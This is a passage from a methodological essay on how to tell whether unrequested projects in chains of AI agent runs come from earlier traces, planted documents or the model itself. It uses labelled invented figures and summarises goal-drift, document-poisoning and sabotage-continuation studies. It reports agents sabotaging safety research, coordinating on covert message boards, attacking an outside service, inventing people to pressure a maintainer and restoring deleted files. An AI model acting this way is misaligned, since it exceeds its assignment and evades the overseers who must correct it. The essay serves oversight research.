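Rerunning night 7 without the plugin line would be a small *trace ablation*, in which an investigator removes or replaces a trace, restarts the chain and sees whether the project continues. Provenance records can show that every plugin commit descends from the note of night 6, but not whether the later runs needed the note, because runs that read it every night might have built plugins even if it had been missing.

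### The rate with the trace and the rate without it

Suppose an investigator copies the library as it stood after night 40 and restarts the chain 20 times, with the same model, harness and nightly instruction. Each restart lasts five nights. A rater who doesn't know how the copies differ reads the new commits and counts the restart as a continuation if any commit serves the plugin system without an authorising path. The investigator then repeats the exercise with 20 copies that lack the trace. The effect of the trace is

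E = P(project | trace, Q) − P(project | no trace, Q)

where Q is the instruction, which stays the same on both sides. If every restart continues with the trace and none without it, E is 1. If the trace makes no difference, E is 0.

One restart per condition would not be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same files on different occasions. The deletion can also have effects unrelated to plugins, since it shortens the notes, moves other lines up and may leave a sentence that no longer makes sense. To control for this, the investigator deletes an unrelated line of the same length, such as a remark about date formats, from another 20 copies. A further set of copies keeps the traces but omits the nightly instruction.

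Invented results for the library might look like this:

| Condition | Restarts that continued, out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in place | 17 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated line deleted | 16 | 0.80 |
| Plugin note deleted | 9 | 0.45 |
| Plugin note and plugin code deleted | 2 | 0.10 |
| Traces in place, instruction removed | 15 | 0.75 |

Deleting an unrelated line costs one continuation, which could easily be chance. Deleting the plugin note costs eight. With the code gone as well, the project nearly disappears, so the note and the code together have an effect of 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. In the order in which the investigator removed them, this splits into

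(0.85 − 0.45) + (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.40 + 0.35

with 0.40 for the note and 0.35 for the code.

The split can depend on which trace is deleted first. Suppose the investigator had deleted the code first and 14 of 20 restarts had continued with only the note. The code would then get 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 and the note 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The total is still 0.75, but the note now looks four times as important as the code. The two traces are partly redundant, since a run that finds half a plugin loader can guess most of what was in the note. Each trace therefore gets more credit when it is deleted second. Averaging the two orders (a method known in game theory as the Shapley value) would give 0.50 for the note and 0.25 for the code, but publishing all four rates is more informative.

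The figures are also rough. A standard 95% interval for the effect of deleting the note is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.27

or about 0.13 to 0.67. Twenty restarts are enough to show that the note matters, but nowhere near enough to show that it matters more than the code. With 100 restarts per condition and the same rates, the margin would be about 0.12.

The split probably also changes as the chain goes on. On night 7 there is a note but no code, so only the note can keep the project going. By night 40 there are 105 commits of code, tests and documentation, and the original line may hardly matter. Repeating the ablation on copies from nights 10, 20 and 40 could show when the project stopped depending on its plan.

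### Taking away the instruction, or changing it

In the last row of the table, 15 of 20 restarts continued working on the plugin system without any instruction. If plugin work were only a means of carrying out the nightly instruction, most should have stopped. This counts against the view that runs only pursue what they were told, but less than it seems to, because a run without an instruction still has to do something, and a notes file listing next steps is the obvious place to look.

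Moving the trace into a chain with another task is a harder test, because runs there already have a different instruction to follow. The investigator could copy the plugin note into the files of a different library, where the nightly instruction is to translate the documentation. If those runs begin building plugins, the note works much like an instruction wherever a run finds it.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. The runs might be keeping to their assignment, or the note might make no sense in the new library. The note should therefore go into a library that could reasonably have plugins. It would also help to give other copies a note of the same length about the assigned work, such as "next: translate the installation guide". If runs ignore that note as well, they may not be reading the file.

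### Histories in which the aim has already changed

Researchers have made similar comparisons in experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each agent one of two goals, high profits or low carbon emissions, and the researchers chose stocks that could each serve only one goal. They scored each run against a baseline with the same model and goal but no competing pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift was 0.2. They ran everything with 20 random seeds.

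One of their settings resembles a chain with a leftover project. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. After up to 64 steps of the temporary goal, the researchers measured what the agent did in the next ten steps. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted.

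Arike and colleagues removed parts of the history to find out what in it caused the drift. They first replaced the whole temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. This is the equal-length control on a larger scale, since the instruction is just as far back but there is no earlier behaviour to imitate. Drift fell sharply on nearly every measure, so distance alone could not explain it.

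Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these exchanges, which suggests that models copy the pattern of earlier replies in their history. But an agent that answers in gibberish can't trade, so it scores badly even when it isn't pursuing an earlier goal. Most of the supporting correlations were also not statistically significant.

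They also swapped histories between models. In 240 runs that continued its own history, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never shown drift in its active trades. It showed some when it continued a history produced by GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o mini did better with Sonnet's history than with its own. A large gap between the two models remained after the swap. Both the history and the model seem to have mattered, although most of the individual differences were again too small to be significant.

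Agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. An ablation of the library could miss a similar difference. If a restarted run adds nothing to the plugin system but leaves it in place, counting new commits will suggest that the project has stopped, even though the next release will still include the plugin system.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated fund with newer models. Seven of them, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 steps, even though emails and news items kept pushing them towards the other goal. In a second test, each of the newer models took over from the same 30-step history, in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued for ten more steps, with ten seeds per model.

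Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and mostly took it further. Models that reason at length before acting resisted it better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini often identified the right goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, which is another reason to restart many times.

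A model that took over inherited both the investments and the messages, which correspond to the code and the note in the library example, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the effect. Some of the apparent drift also came from the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that it should reinvest the stocks it already held.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues came close to keeping the trace and changing the assignment. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the original prompt to require low emissions and left the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of the same Claude model usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. However, the emails in the second phase also contained arguments for profit,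 so the history was not the only influence favoring the old goal.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at obeying the system prompt, but among the worst at departing from an inherited history. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, but had no trouble changing goals when the prompt changed. Whether a model follows the system prompt or the user is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will continue half-finished work it finds. This matters for OpenAI's plan to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, because a half-built plugin loader doesn't contain any instructions.

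The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over a history that had drifted under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker because the task was simpler, with fewer possible actions.

Unlike runs in a stateless chain, the models in these experiments saw the whole history, in a form that looked like their own past replies. A run that opens a notes file can more easily treat what it reads as somebody else's opinion. The models are also all more than a year old, and the strongest agents of late 2026 may respond quite differently.

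### Finding a planted document by deleting it

A planted project suits ablation because the researcher who planted it knows where it came from. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a chain of three agents that prepared reports from a shared store of documents, and the system saved each session's output back into the store. To 90 ordinary documents they added one that looked like company policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers where the rules forbade them.

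Their main measure is the same subtraction as E, the rate of forbidden identifiers with the planted document minus the rate without it. It averaged 0.692 for 65 documents and their main model, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 for four other models. The 0.692 average leaves out five planted documents that had no measurable effect because the model was already including the identifiers without them. Counting those as zeros would lower it to about 0.64.

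Those five cases show a weakness of the measure. If a model would do something anyway, adding a trace can't raise the rate, even if the trace would have been enough on its own. An investigator who found E = 0 for the plugin note should therefore look at the two rates as well as the difference, because E is 0 both when hardly any run builds plugins (0.05 and 0.05) and when nearly every run does, with or without the note (0.95 and 0.95).

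The effect persisted in a smaller set of cases followed over 20 sessions. The share of outputs free of forbidden identifiers had fallen to about 19% of its starting level by the fifth session and was still at that level in the twentieth. In chains without the planted document, that share rose slightly.

Ahad and colleagues then tested whether deleting documents could identify the one responsible. They first confirmed that the behaviour recurred, then removed one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the agents several times after each removal. They flagged the first document whose removal ended the behaviour as the suspected cause. This procedure found the planted document in 21 of 24 scenarios (87.5%), excluding one where the behaviour did not recur. It flagged no document in any of 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true false-alarm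 rate could still be as high as about 20%.

In the other three scenarios, the behaviour continued after the planted document was deleted. The main model kept including patient identifiers in all six repetitions. The researchers attributed this to the model itself, which they said picked up the habit from clinical vocabulary in the accumulated records. But some of those records were outputs from earlier sessions, which the document had already influenced. The model might have had the habit from the start, or it might have copied it from those outputs. Deleting the earlier outputs along with the document would help to distinguish these explanations.

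Reading the logs worked much worse than deletion. Ahad and colleagues tested three existing methods of assigning blame on 64 cases in which a planted document was responsible. One method attributed every case to the model, another attributed half of them to it, and the third was inconclusive. In the library case, such methods can mistake a planted project for a self-originated one, because an agent following a planted policy looks much like an agent that made up the policy itself.

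Adding an identifier to a report is a recurring habit rather than a project. The models were also fairly small open ones. The method should work on a plugin system, but it would take longer because each rerun would have to last several nights.

### Continuing what an earlier run began

Tests of whether a model continues earlier misconduct address the same question for actions that are clearly wrong. The UK AISI has developed one in which the model's context already contains reasoning and actions that begin an attempt to sabotage AI safety research, and the evaluators observe what the model does next. They used it in 2026 on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

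The institute pairs this with another test, in which the model works on safety research and nothing in its history suggests sabotage. Together, the tests give roughly the two rates that E compares. As a hypothetical example, if a model sabotages research in 1% of ordinary cases and 10% of continued ones, the history accounts for nine percentage points. But to isolate the effect of the history, both tests would need the same tasks and files, with only the incriminating history removed from one.

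A low score on such a test wouldn't show that the model avoids continuing inherited projects in general. Developers train models to recognise sabotage, and a model that refuses to continue sabotage may still finish a plugin system, since nothing about plugins looks wrong. A version of the test for harmless projects would be easy to build. The evaluator would give the model a history in which an earlier run had started an unrequested feature, and record whether the model continued the feature, went back to the assigned task, or told the user what it had found.

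The evaluator also has to write the opening text or take it from elsewhere. If the model can detect that it didn't write that text, it may treat the situation as a test and behave unusually well. An actual chain avoids part of this problem because its traces come from real runs and are a normal part of what later runs receive.

### OpenAI's erased board as an unplanned ablation

When OpenAI replaced its software repository on 6 July 2026, it removed every message on the agents' first board. It then ran more agents on the same kind of test. This was in effect an ablation, though OpenAI hadn't intended it as an experiment. Agents working on ExploitGym had been using the old board in late June. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from that period, dated 26 June. It shows an agent finding a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

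Agents resumed the practice almost at once. The first agents in the investigators' collection started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were exchanging messages. Around six hours later, an agent that didn't know about this exchange used a different method to start what became the main board. So within about 26 hours, agents had started a board at least twice without any old messages to read.

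Wiping the repository didn't end the practice, which is good evidence that the messages of May and June weren't necessary for a board to exist in July. It is much weaker evidence about why the practice returned, because several other things either stayed the same or changed along with the messages.

The most important thing that remained was the model, which OpenAI had trained while the old board existed, so its weights could have preserved the habit. The impossible tasks and the very large number of agents trying to solve them also remained.

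The erasure was incomplete in another sense. Even before anybody left a message, agents could see from the repository's ordinary records that others were downloading software through it, which suggested that somebody might read a message left there. Researchers at OpenAI also told the investigators that these models had tended to improvise message boards of several kinds since at least May. Some of these may have been outside the repository, where the erasure would not have removed them, though nobody has reported that the July agents read any of them.

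At the same time, OpenAI made the repository harder to misuse by withdrawing a shared password and restricting the requests that agents could make. These changes should have made a new board less likely, so they can't explain its return. They may explain why the new agents used a different method from the old ones.

The largest gap is the lack of a parallel group of agents that kept the old board. Without one, and with only one erasure, E can't be calculated. The old messages may have had a large effect on how fast agents organised or what they worked on, even though a board would have appeared without them. For instance, with the old messages to read, the founder of the main board could have skipped the hours it took to think of leaving one.

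A planned version would have started several groups of agents on the same tasks. One group would get the old board, another an empty repository, and a third a repository with as many entries as the old board but no messages in them. OpenAI preserved the old repository's storage when it took the system offline, so the material for the first group may still exist. But the company has locked away the model that most of the agents ran on.

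The events of 19 July partly illustrate the opposite condition, in which the traces survive and the model changes. The model that found the earlier agents' material came from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, but the final stages of its training were different. Its agents recovered access that the earlier agents had once had. The material was clearly useful to them, but nobody ran the same model without it to see whether it would have recovered the access anyway.

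### Copies that survive

A project may survive a deletion because the investigator missed a copy of the plan. By night 40, the plan for the plugin system might be in the notes, the task list, a design document, a dozen commit messages and the names of several folders. If any one of these is enough to keep the project going, deleting a single one will not stop it. An investigator who tests them one at a time could then wrongly conclude that the traces don't matter, when the project continues because other copies remain.

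The one-at-a-time procedure of Ahad and colleagues has this weakness, and they note that an attacker could spread a planted instruction over several documents. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten traces have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so restarting each 20 times would take 20,480 restarts. Removing all ten first and confirming that the project stops takes fewer restarts. The investigator can then put the traces back one at a time to find out which are enough to restart it. A paraphrase left behind, such as "extension points", would invalidate the first step.

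Removing the traces in July would have meant searching many places. When OpenAI shut down the agents' boards on 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories within the system that agents had used for messages. Wijk and colleagues also describe two agents that agreed to check continually that a shared file was still in place and unaltered, so that it would survive if either of them crashed. Deleting that file once would have tested very little, because an agent's script was there to restore it.

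### Runs that notice something is missing

A run may also realise that somebody has removed something. On the July board, a file that a team of agents depended on disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. A teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown in case anyone objected, and then put the file back. The responsible agent later returned and thanked it.

Suppose the investigator deletes the library's plugin code but forgets the tests that earlier runs wrote for it. Those tests now fail. The nightly instruction is to keep the tests passing, so a run that rebuilds the plugin loader is doing assigned work that the investigator created by accident. Even if the investigator deletes the tests too, other files may still try to load the missing code, and the version history still lists 105 plugin commits. A careful run could restore the code from that history in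 a few minutes and record that it had repaired damage.

Noticing the gap can also make a run stop. If a whole feature has vanished, the run may reasonably infer that the maintainer didn't want it. The project would then end because of that inference, and E would overstate how much the project had depended on the note.

The best protection is to build a copy in which the plugin system never existed. The investigator would replay the library's history without the 105 commits, remove the related notes and tests, and check that everything still works before restarting. This could take days, because bug fixes that relied on plugin code would have to be rewritten. A quicker check is to remove a different feature of about the same size from another set of copies and see how often runs restore it. If they restore it as often as the plugin system, the plugin system's return reflects how runs treat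 missing code more than anything specific to plugins.

Excluding every restart whose reasoning shows that the run noticed the gap could make the project look more fragile than it is, because the runs that study the history most closely may also be the most inclined to continue old work. It would be safer to report the rates both with and without those restarts.

### What keeps a project going and who began it

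Ablation measures how later runs respond to a trace, and who wrote the trace makes no difference to that response unless the trace names its author. Suppose the maintainer, rather than a run, had written "next: build a plugin system" on night 6. Later runs would have read the same words in the same file, and the restarts could still have come out at 17, 16, 9, 2 and 15, but the project would have been assigned. If a run had copied the line from a stranger's bug report, the figures could again have been the same, but the project would have been planted.

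A small effect is just as ambiguous about origins. Runs would build a plugin system without any notes if the nightly instruction asked for one, or if the model's training strongly favoured plugins. Removing the instruction as well would help to tell these apart, but if the project continues without either, its author is still unidentified.

An investigator can get closer to the project's origin by moving the ablation back to night 6. The run that wrote the note had read the instruction, the code and perhaps some bug reports. Restarting that night without a particular bug report would show whether the report prompted the idea. If 12 of 20 restarts propose plugins with the report in place and only one does without it, the report was a large part of the cause. Somebody still has to read what the stranger wrote to judge whether the project counts as planted, since a complaint that the library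 is hard to extend is very different from a request for a plugin system.

The two restarts that continued after the note and the code were gone may have found a paraphrase somewhere in the files, or they may have thought of a plugin system independently. Even a thorough deletion leaves a library shaped by 40 nights of work, including bug fixes written with plugins in mind. To find out whether the idea would come up without any of that, the investigator has to restart from the library as it was before night 1.

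## Starting again from nothing and seeing what recurs

To find out whether plugins would come up again, an investigator makes 20 copies of the library as it was before night 1 and starts a new chain on each. A *fresh run* is one that starts this way, from the original instruction and environment and without the traces under study. Each new chain uses the same model and harness as the original and runs for ten nights, long enough to include night 6, when the original chain took up its project.

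This only works if the copies stay separate from the original and from each other. If the maintainer has since published the library, a new run that searches the web might find the finished plugin system and copy the idea. The original chain also received bug reports over several weeks. The investigator can replay the same reports on the same nights, but by night 8 a new chain may have rewritten the function that a report describes.

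In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) went further and froze the surroundings completely. Their agents worked in folders of invented public-service records, such as staffing tables for hospital wards. They received no new files or replies from colleagues, so anything an agent wrote came from the prompt, the original files or its own earlier work. Freezing the library would remove much of the assigned job, since nobody would report new bugs, but it would also stop strangers from suggesting a project halfway through.

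The original model may no longer be available either. By the time Kozachek and Srivastava added more runs, their provider had stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4, so they had to use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Deciding in advance what counts as the same project

Whether a project recurs depends on how broadly the investigator describes it. One new chain might add hooks, which let other programmers' code run at set moments. Another might add a settings file that turns built-in features on and off. Both count as recurrences if the original project is described as "makes the library more flexible", but neither does if it is described as "loads plugins from a folder". An investigator who chose the description after reading the results could get almost any recurrence rate.

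So the investigator has to write the rule down before the first chain starts. For the library, a project might count if it has commits on at least two nights and no authorising path, and it might count as a plugin system if it lets other programmers add features without changing the library's code. The hooks would then qualify, but the settings file wouldn't. The investigator can try the rule on a few practice chains, correct it, and leave those chains out of the results.

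The original chain has to stay out of the count too. The investigator is studying plugins only because that chain built them, so including it would turn 3 cases in 20 into 4 in 21 and make plugins look more common than they are.

Criteria that a rater can count, such as commits on two nights, are safer than judgments of whether a project is substantial. Kozachek and Srivastava had specialists rate how substantial their agents' work was, and pairs of raters agreed only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.36). Their main measure counts a run as productive if the agent creates anything or sets itself a task, so an empty file scores the same as a long report. They therefore also sorted the runs by what the files contained.

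### Fourteen chains in twenty, and three

Suppose that 14 of the 20 new chains start some project that nobody requested, and 3 of those start a plugin system. The observed rates are 0.70 and 0.15, but with only 20 chains the true rates could be quite different. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for a share p observed in n chains is Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

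It gives about 0.48 to 0.85 for starting any project and 0.05 to 0.36 for starting a plugin system. (The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the lower limit for plugins slightly below zero.)

Even if no chain had started a plugin system, the investigator couldn't conclude that the model never does so from this starting point. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in 20 chains is (1 − r)²⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.14, so seeing no cases is compatible with a rate of nearly one chain in seven. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 chains with no cases.

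It is tempting to get a larger sample by counting runs, since 20 chains of ten nights contain 200 of them. But a run on night 7 that continues a plan from night 6 is hardly a second, independent decision to build plugins. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each chain and ρ measures how alike runs in the same chain are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.8, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 200 / 8.2 ≈ 24 independent ones. It is simpler to count chains.

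Notes can also make the runs in a chain less alike. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks from their small agent when they encouraged it to record each task with its actions and outcome, presumably because later runs could see what was already done. Counting chains avoids the need to work out which effect is larger.

The rates also apply only to ten nights. Six of the 20 chains (0.30) started no projects in that time. If chains kept starting projects at the same steady rate, the share that had started at least one by night 40 would be 1 − 0.30⁴ ≈ 0.99. Comparing ten-night chains with a forty-night original would make the original look more unusual than it was.

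### Taking away the instruction or changing the model

Repeating the original conditions shows how often this combination of model, instruction and library leads to an extra project, but not how much each part contributes. The investigator can run another 20 chains without the nightly instruction to see whether the assignment matters, and 20 more with another company's model to see whether the model does. Invented results might look like this:

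| Chains | Any unrequested project | Plugin system |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same instruction | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Same model, no instruction | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Another model, same instruction | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When a chain has no instruction, everything it does is unrequested, even fixing bugs, so the 17 is hard to compare with the 14. The plugin figures are easier to compare and hardly differ, so the plugins don't seem to come from the instruction to fix bugs and keep the tests passing.

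The other model starts far fewer projects. The difference between 14 and 5 chains is 0.45 as a proportion, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.73, so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference in plugin systems could easily be chance. If three plugin chains fell at random among the 40 chains in the two groups, all three would be in the first group about 12% of the time.

These results suggest that the model tends to start projects whichever chain it is in, but that its choice of project depends mostly on the chain. Suppose the 14 chains include three plugin systems, three command-line tools, two documentation websites, two new settings systems and four projects that appear only once. Then only 8 of the 91 possible pairs of chains, about 9%, have the same type of project. Within a chain, each night's work will usually continue the previous night's project.

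Three of the 14 projects were plugin systems, which is more than one would expect if every conceivable project were equally likely. The chain's history therefore doesn't entirely determine the choice, and something about the model or the library probably favours plugins. This also helps explain why two restarts went on building plugins after the notes and code were deleted, since some chains build them with no history at all. If the run on night 6 had written nothing about plugins, the library would probably still have acquired a side project, but most likely a different one.

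If the other model had also started 14 projects, the investigator couldn't have told whether the library prompted them or similar training gave both models the habit. Repeating the comparison on a different library would help separate these explanations.

### What agents do without a task

Most published experiments of this kind remove the task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six models a memory store and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and wrote a private note to itself at the end of each cycle. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took on projects that lasted several cycles in all six of their runs. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature in all three of its runs, while Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time.

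As in the library, runs of the same model repeated the same habit but chose different projects. One GPT-5 run built systems for managing personal knowledge. An o3 run began by outlining what it knew about ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants can also mark paths to avoid, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, but found four bugs by tracing through the code.

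Szeider describes some models as adopting a single pattern "deterministically", but three runs per model are too few to establish this. By Wilson's formula, three out of three is compatible with a true rate of only 44%. The experiment also used settings that make a model's output less varied, and the prompt told agents they were designed for "continuous exploration", which gave them little encouragement to do nothing. The agents kept their full message history from one cycle to the next, so each run was one long session rather than a chain of stateless runs.

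An informal experiment by a software engineer comes closer to a chain. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a clean computer each and told them only to decide for themselves what to do. Each agent chose a goal, worked on it and restarted, and the next round began from what the last had left. After 42 rounds each, Claude had built an elaborate version of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die, and Codex had built a to-do app.

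Ou then repeated the experiment many times from a clean machine, and each agent chose the same theme every time. Claude sometimes wrote in Python and other times in C or Go, so the result depends on treating these versions as the same project, which seems reasonable. Unlike in the library example, the choice of project came from the model rather than from the chain.

The post doesn't give the number of restarts. With five, the true rate could be as low as 57%, and with twenty, 84%. Ou points out that a computer with a terminal strongly suggests writing code, and that the experiment didn't compare model versions or control the randomness setting. An empty machine may also bring out a model's usual practice project when a working library would not. The same may be true of the calculators and number checkers that Nachkov and colleagues saw.

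The much larger experiment by Kozachek and Srivastava shows that many models start nothing. They ran ten models, mostly small or more than a year old, under three open-ended prompts, one of which was "Do what you want." The agent created something or set itself a task in only 18.7% of 1,800 runs in the public-service folders, compared with 16.0% of 750 runs in a nearly empty sandbox. In about a third of the runs in the folders, the agent said it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

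Individual models' rates in the folders ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B. The models ranked in much the same order in the sandbox (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order), which fits the idea that the habit belongs to the model. But Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 10.7% in the sandbox to 32.2% in the folders, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. The averages barely moved because changes like these largely cancelled out. So a model's rate on an empty machine is a poor predictor of its rate in a particular library.

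A high rate did not mean ambitious work. In just over half of Apertus's open-ended runs, the agent wrote only boilerplate, such as very short files or generic templates. These were also single runs of at most 50 steps, so they can't show whether a later run would have continued anything the agents began.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes six long-running agents whose self-directed messages became easier to tell apart over time. We would expect this if each agent builds on its own history, but the six ran on four different models, which could account for some of the difference. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so comparing the agents within each pair would be a better test of what history adds.

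None of these experiments tests the first row of the table, in which a chain has a specific job and might also take up something else. One of Ou's earlier trials came closer, with a team of agents in separate roles, including one that proposed goals, working on a piece of software for a week. The team's changes became smaller and more trivial, and it never suggested anything that would have required rethinking the design. This is only one chain, but it suggests that an agent that invents projects on an empty machine may not do so when it has a codebase to maintain.

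### The UK's 122 runs of one exercise

AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026 looks like a large fresh-run experiment, because agents attempted the same kind of challenge 122 times. Agents took unsanctioned action in ten runs (8.2%). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer.

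If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for this rate would be roughly 5% to 14%. But some agents reused what others had left behind, so anywhere from one to ten runs (0.8% to 8.2% of the total) could have begun such behaviour without another agent's example.

To narrow this down, AISI could find when each agent first read something another agent had left, and count only what happened before then as fresh. This would require precise times, because all the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July.

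Besides the different models and the faulty prompts, the exercise also used two versions of the simulated network. The overall rate of 8.2% describes this mixture of conditions and may not be close to the rate for any one model with a correct prompt. It also measures how often agents used forbidden means, not how often they took up a new project. AISI believes the agents were trying to complete the exercise.

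### Independent inventions on OpenAI's board

An agent at OpenAI described a shared board in June, and agents started two more on 8 July. Each of the three relied on a different feature of the software repository, so the idea of a shared board recurred without a common technique. A copied technique would have been a sign that the later agents were following earlier ones.

The two personal mailboxes are a more doubtful case, because the first agent had announced its mailbox on a board that the second could read. But the second agent used a different name for its mailbox and described the arrangement in its reasoning as a break with existing practice, which supports the view of Wijk and colleagues that it had the idea independently. Both agents were also responding to the same problem, an overlong list of messages, which could explain the recurrence just as well as shared training could.

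No one can calculate a rate from these cases either. For the two boards, the denominator would be the number of agents that had a chance to start one without having seen another. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but not how many were running before the first board appeared. After that, any agent that found a board was no longer starting without an example.

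OpenAI selected nearly all of the transcripts for contact with the main board, so they can't supply the missing baseline or show how common such contact was. About 700 of the board's roughly 1,200 users (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, those 700 would be 3.5% of the total.

Neither percentage shows how much difference the board made. Measuring that would require knowing how often similar agents attacked outside systems without ever finding the board. The agents that used the board weren't typical even before they found it, since many had impossible tasks and had already begun to search the repository for another way to pass. The part of each transcript before the agent reached the board is of limited help because it too comes only from agents that eventually got there.

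A random sample of all the agents OpenAI launched would be much more useful. If none of 300 randomly chosen agents had tried to contact others before seeing a board, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Investigators could also compare agents that found the board with agents that did not, where both had the same task and had run for equally long.

### Combining the three methods

Of the studies discussed so far, the planted-document experiments by Ahad and colleagues come closest to combining tracing, removal and fresh runs. But they planted the document themselves, so they already knew that the behaviour did not originate with a run. Wijk and colleagues traced many messages to their writers but could not rerun the main model because they had no access to it. Szeider, Ou, and Kozachek and Srivastava all started agents afresh, but none then picked one project and removed its traces.

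One obstacle is the number of runs required. For the library, the five removal conditions with 20 restarts of five nights each would take 500 runs, and the three sets of fresh chains would take another 600. That might be feasible for an ordinary maintenance job. But Carlini's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, so 20 fresh copies of the whole project would take almost 40,000. For a chain of that size, an investigator would probably have to repeat only the first few days and would miss projects that usually start later.

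## Whether the extra project serves the assigned task

A run that introduced the plugin system may have done so to serve its assignment. Perhaps most of the library's bug reports came from users who wanted it to behave differently, and the run concluded that plugins would let them change it themselves. The project would then be a way of dealing with bugs, even though nobody requested it. If later runs would build plugins whatever happened to the bugs, the plugin system has become an aim in its own right.

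The plugin work serves the assigned task only if it depends on that task. An investigator can test this by supplying the assigned result so the run doesn't have to produce it, replacing the assignment, or making the two aims conflict. Measuring whether plugins reduce bug reports isn't enough, because a run could build a useless plugin system expecting fewer bugs, or a useful one for some other reason.

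### Supplying the result for free

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that is useful here. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would be just as content to do something else were that outcome guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were sure to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

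In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π when it could have followed another, π′. It intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it]

where U is the agent's utility and E is the expected value. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which keeps side effects out of Y. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

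Nobody can look up a coding agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

Here M is the agent's situation and Γ(M) is the policy the agent adopts in it. If the policy changes once the outcome is guaranteed, the agent was acting to bring about that outcome. The two versions agree for an ideal agent that always adopts the best policy for its situation and changes policy only when it gains from the change.

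They tried this on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get help to the user. They also told the model to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word. As a control, they had the user say "apple" instead, and the model carried on, which shows that it wasn't reacting to just any change in the conversation.

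For the library, the investigator can start from the copy made after night 40, from which 17 of 20 restarts continued the plugin system. The investigator then runs 20 new restarts with every bug closed, every test passing, and no reports arriving for five nights. If 13 still build plugins, the drop from 17 is 0.20 as a proportion, with a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.46, so it could be due to chance. Nearly all should have stopped if the runs had been building plugins only to deal with the open bugs.

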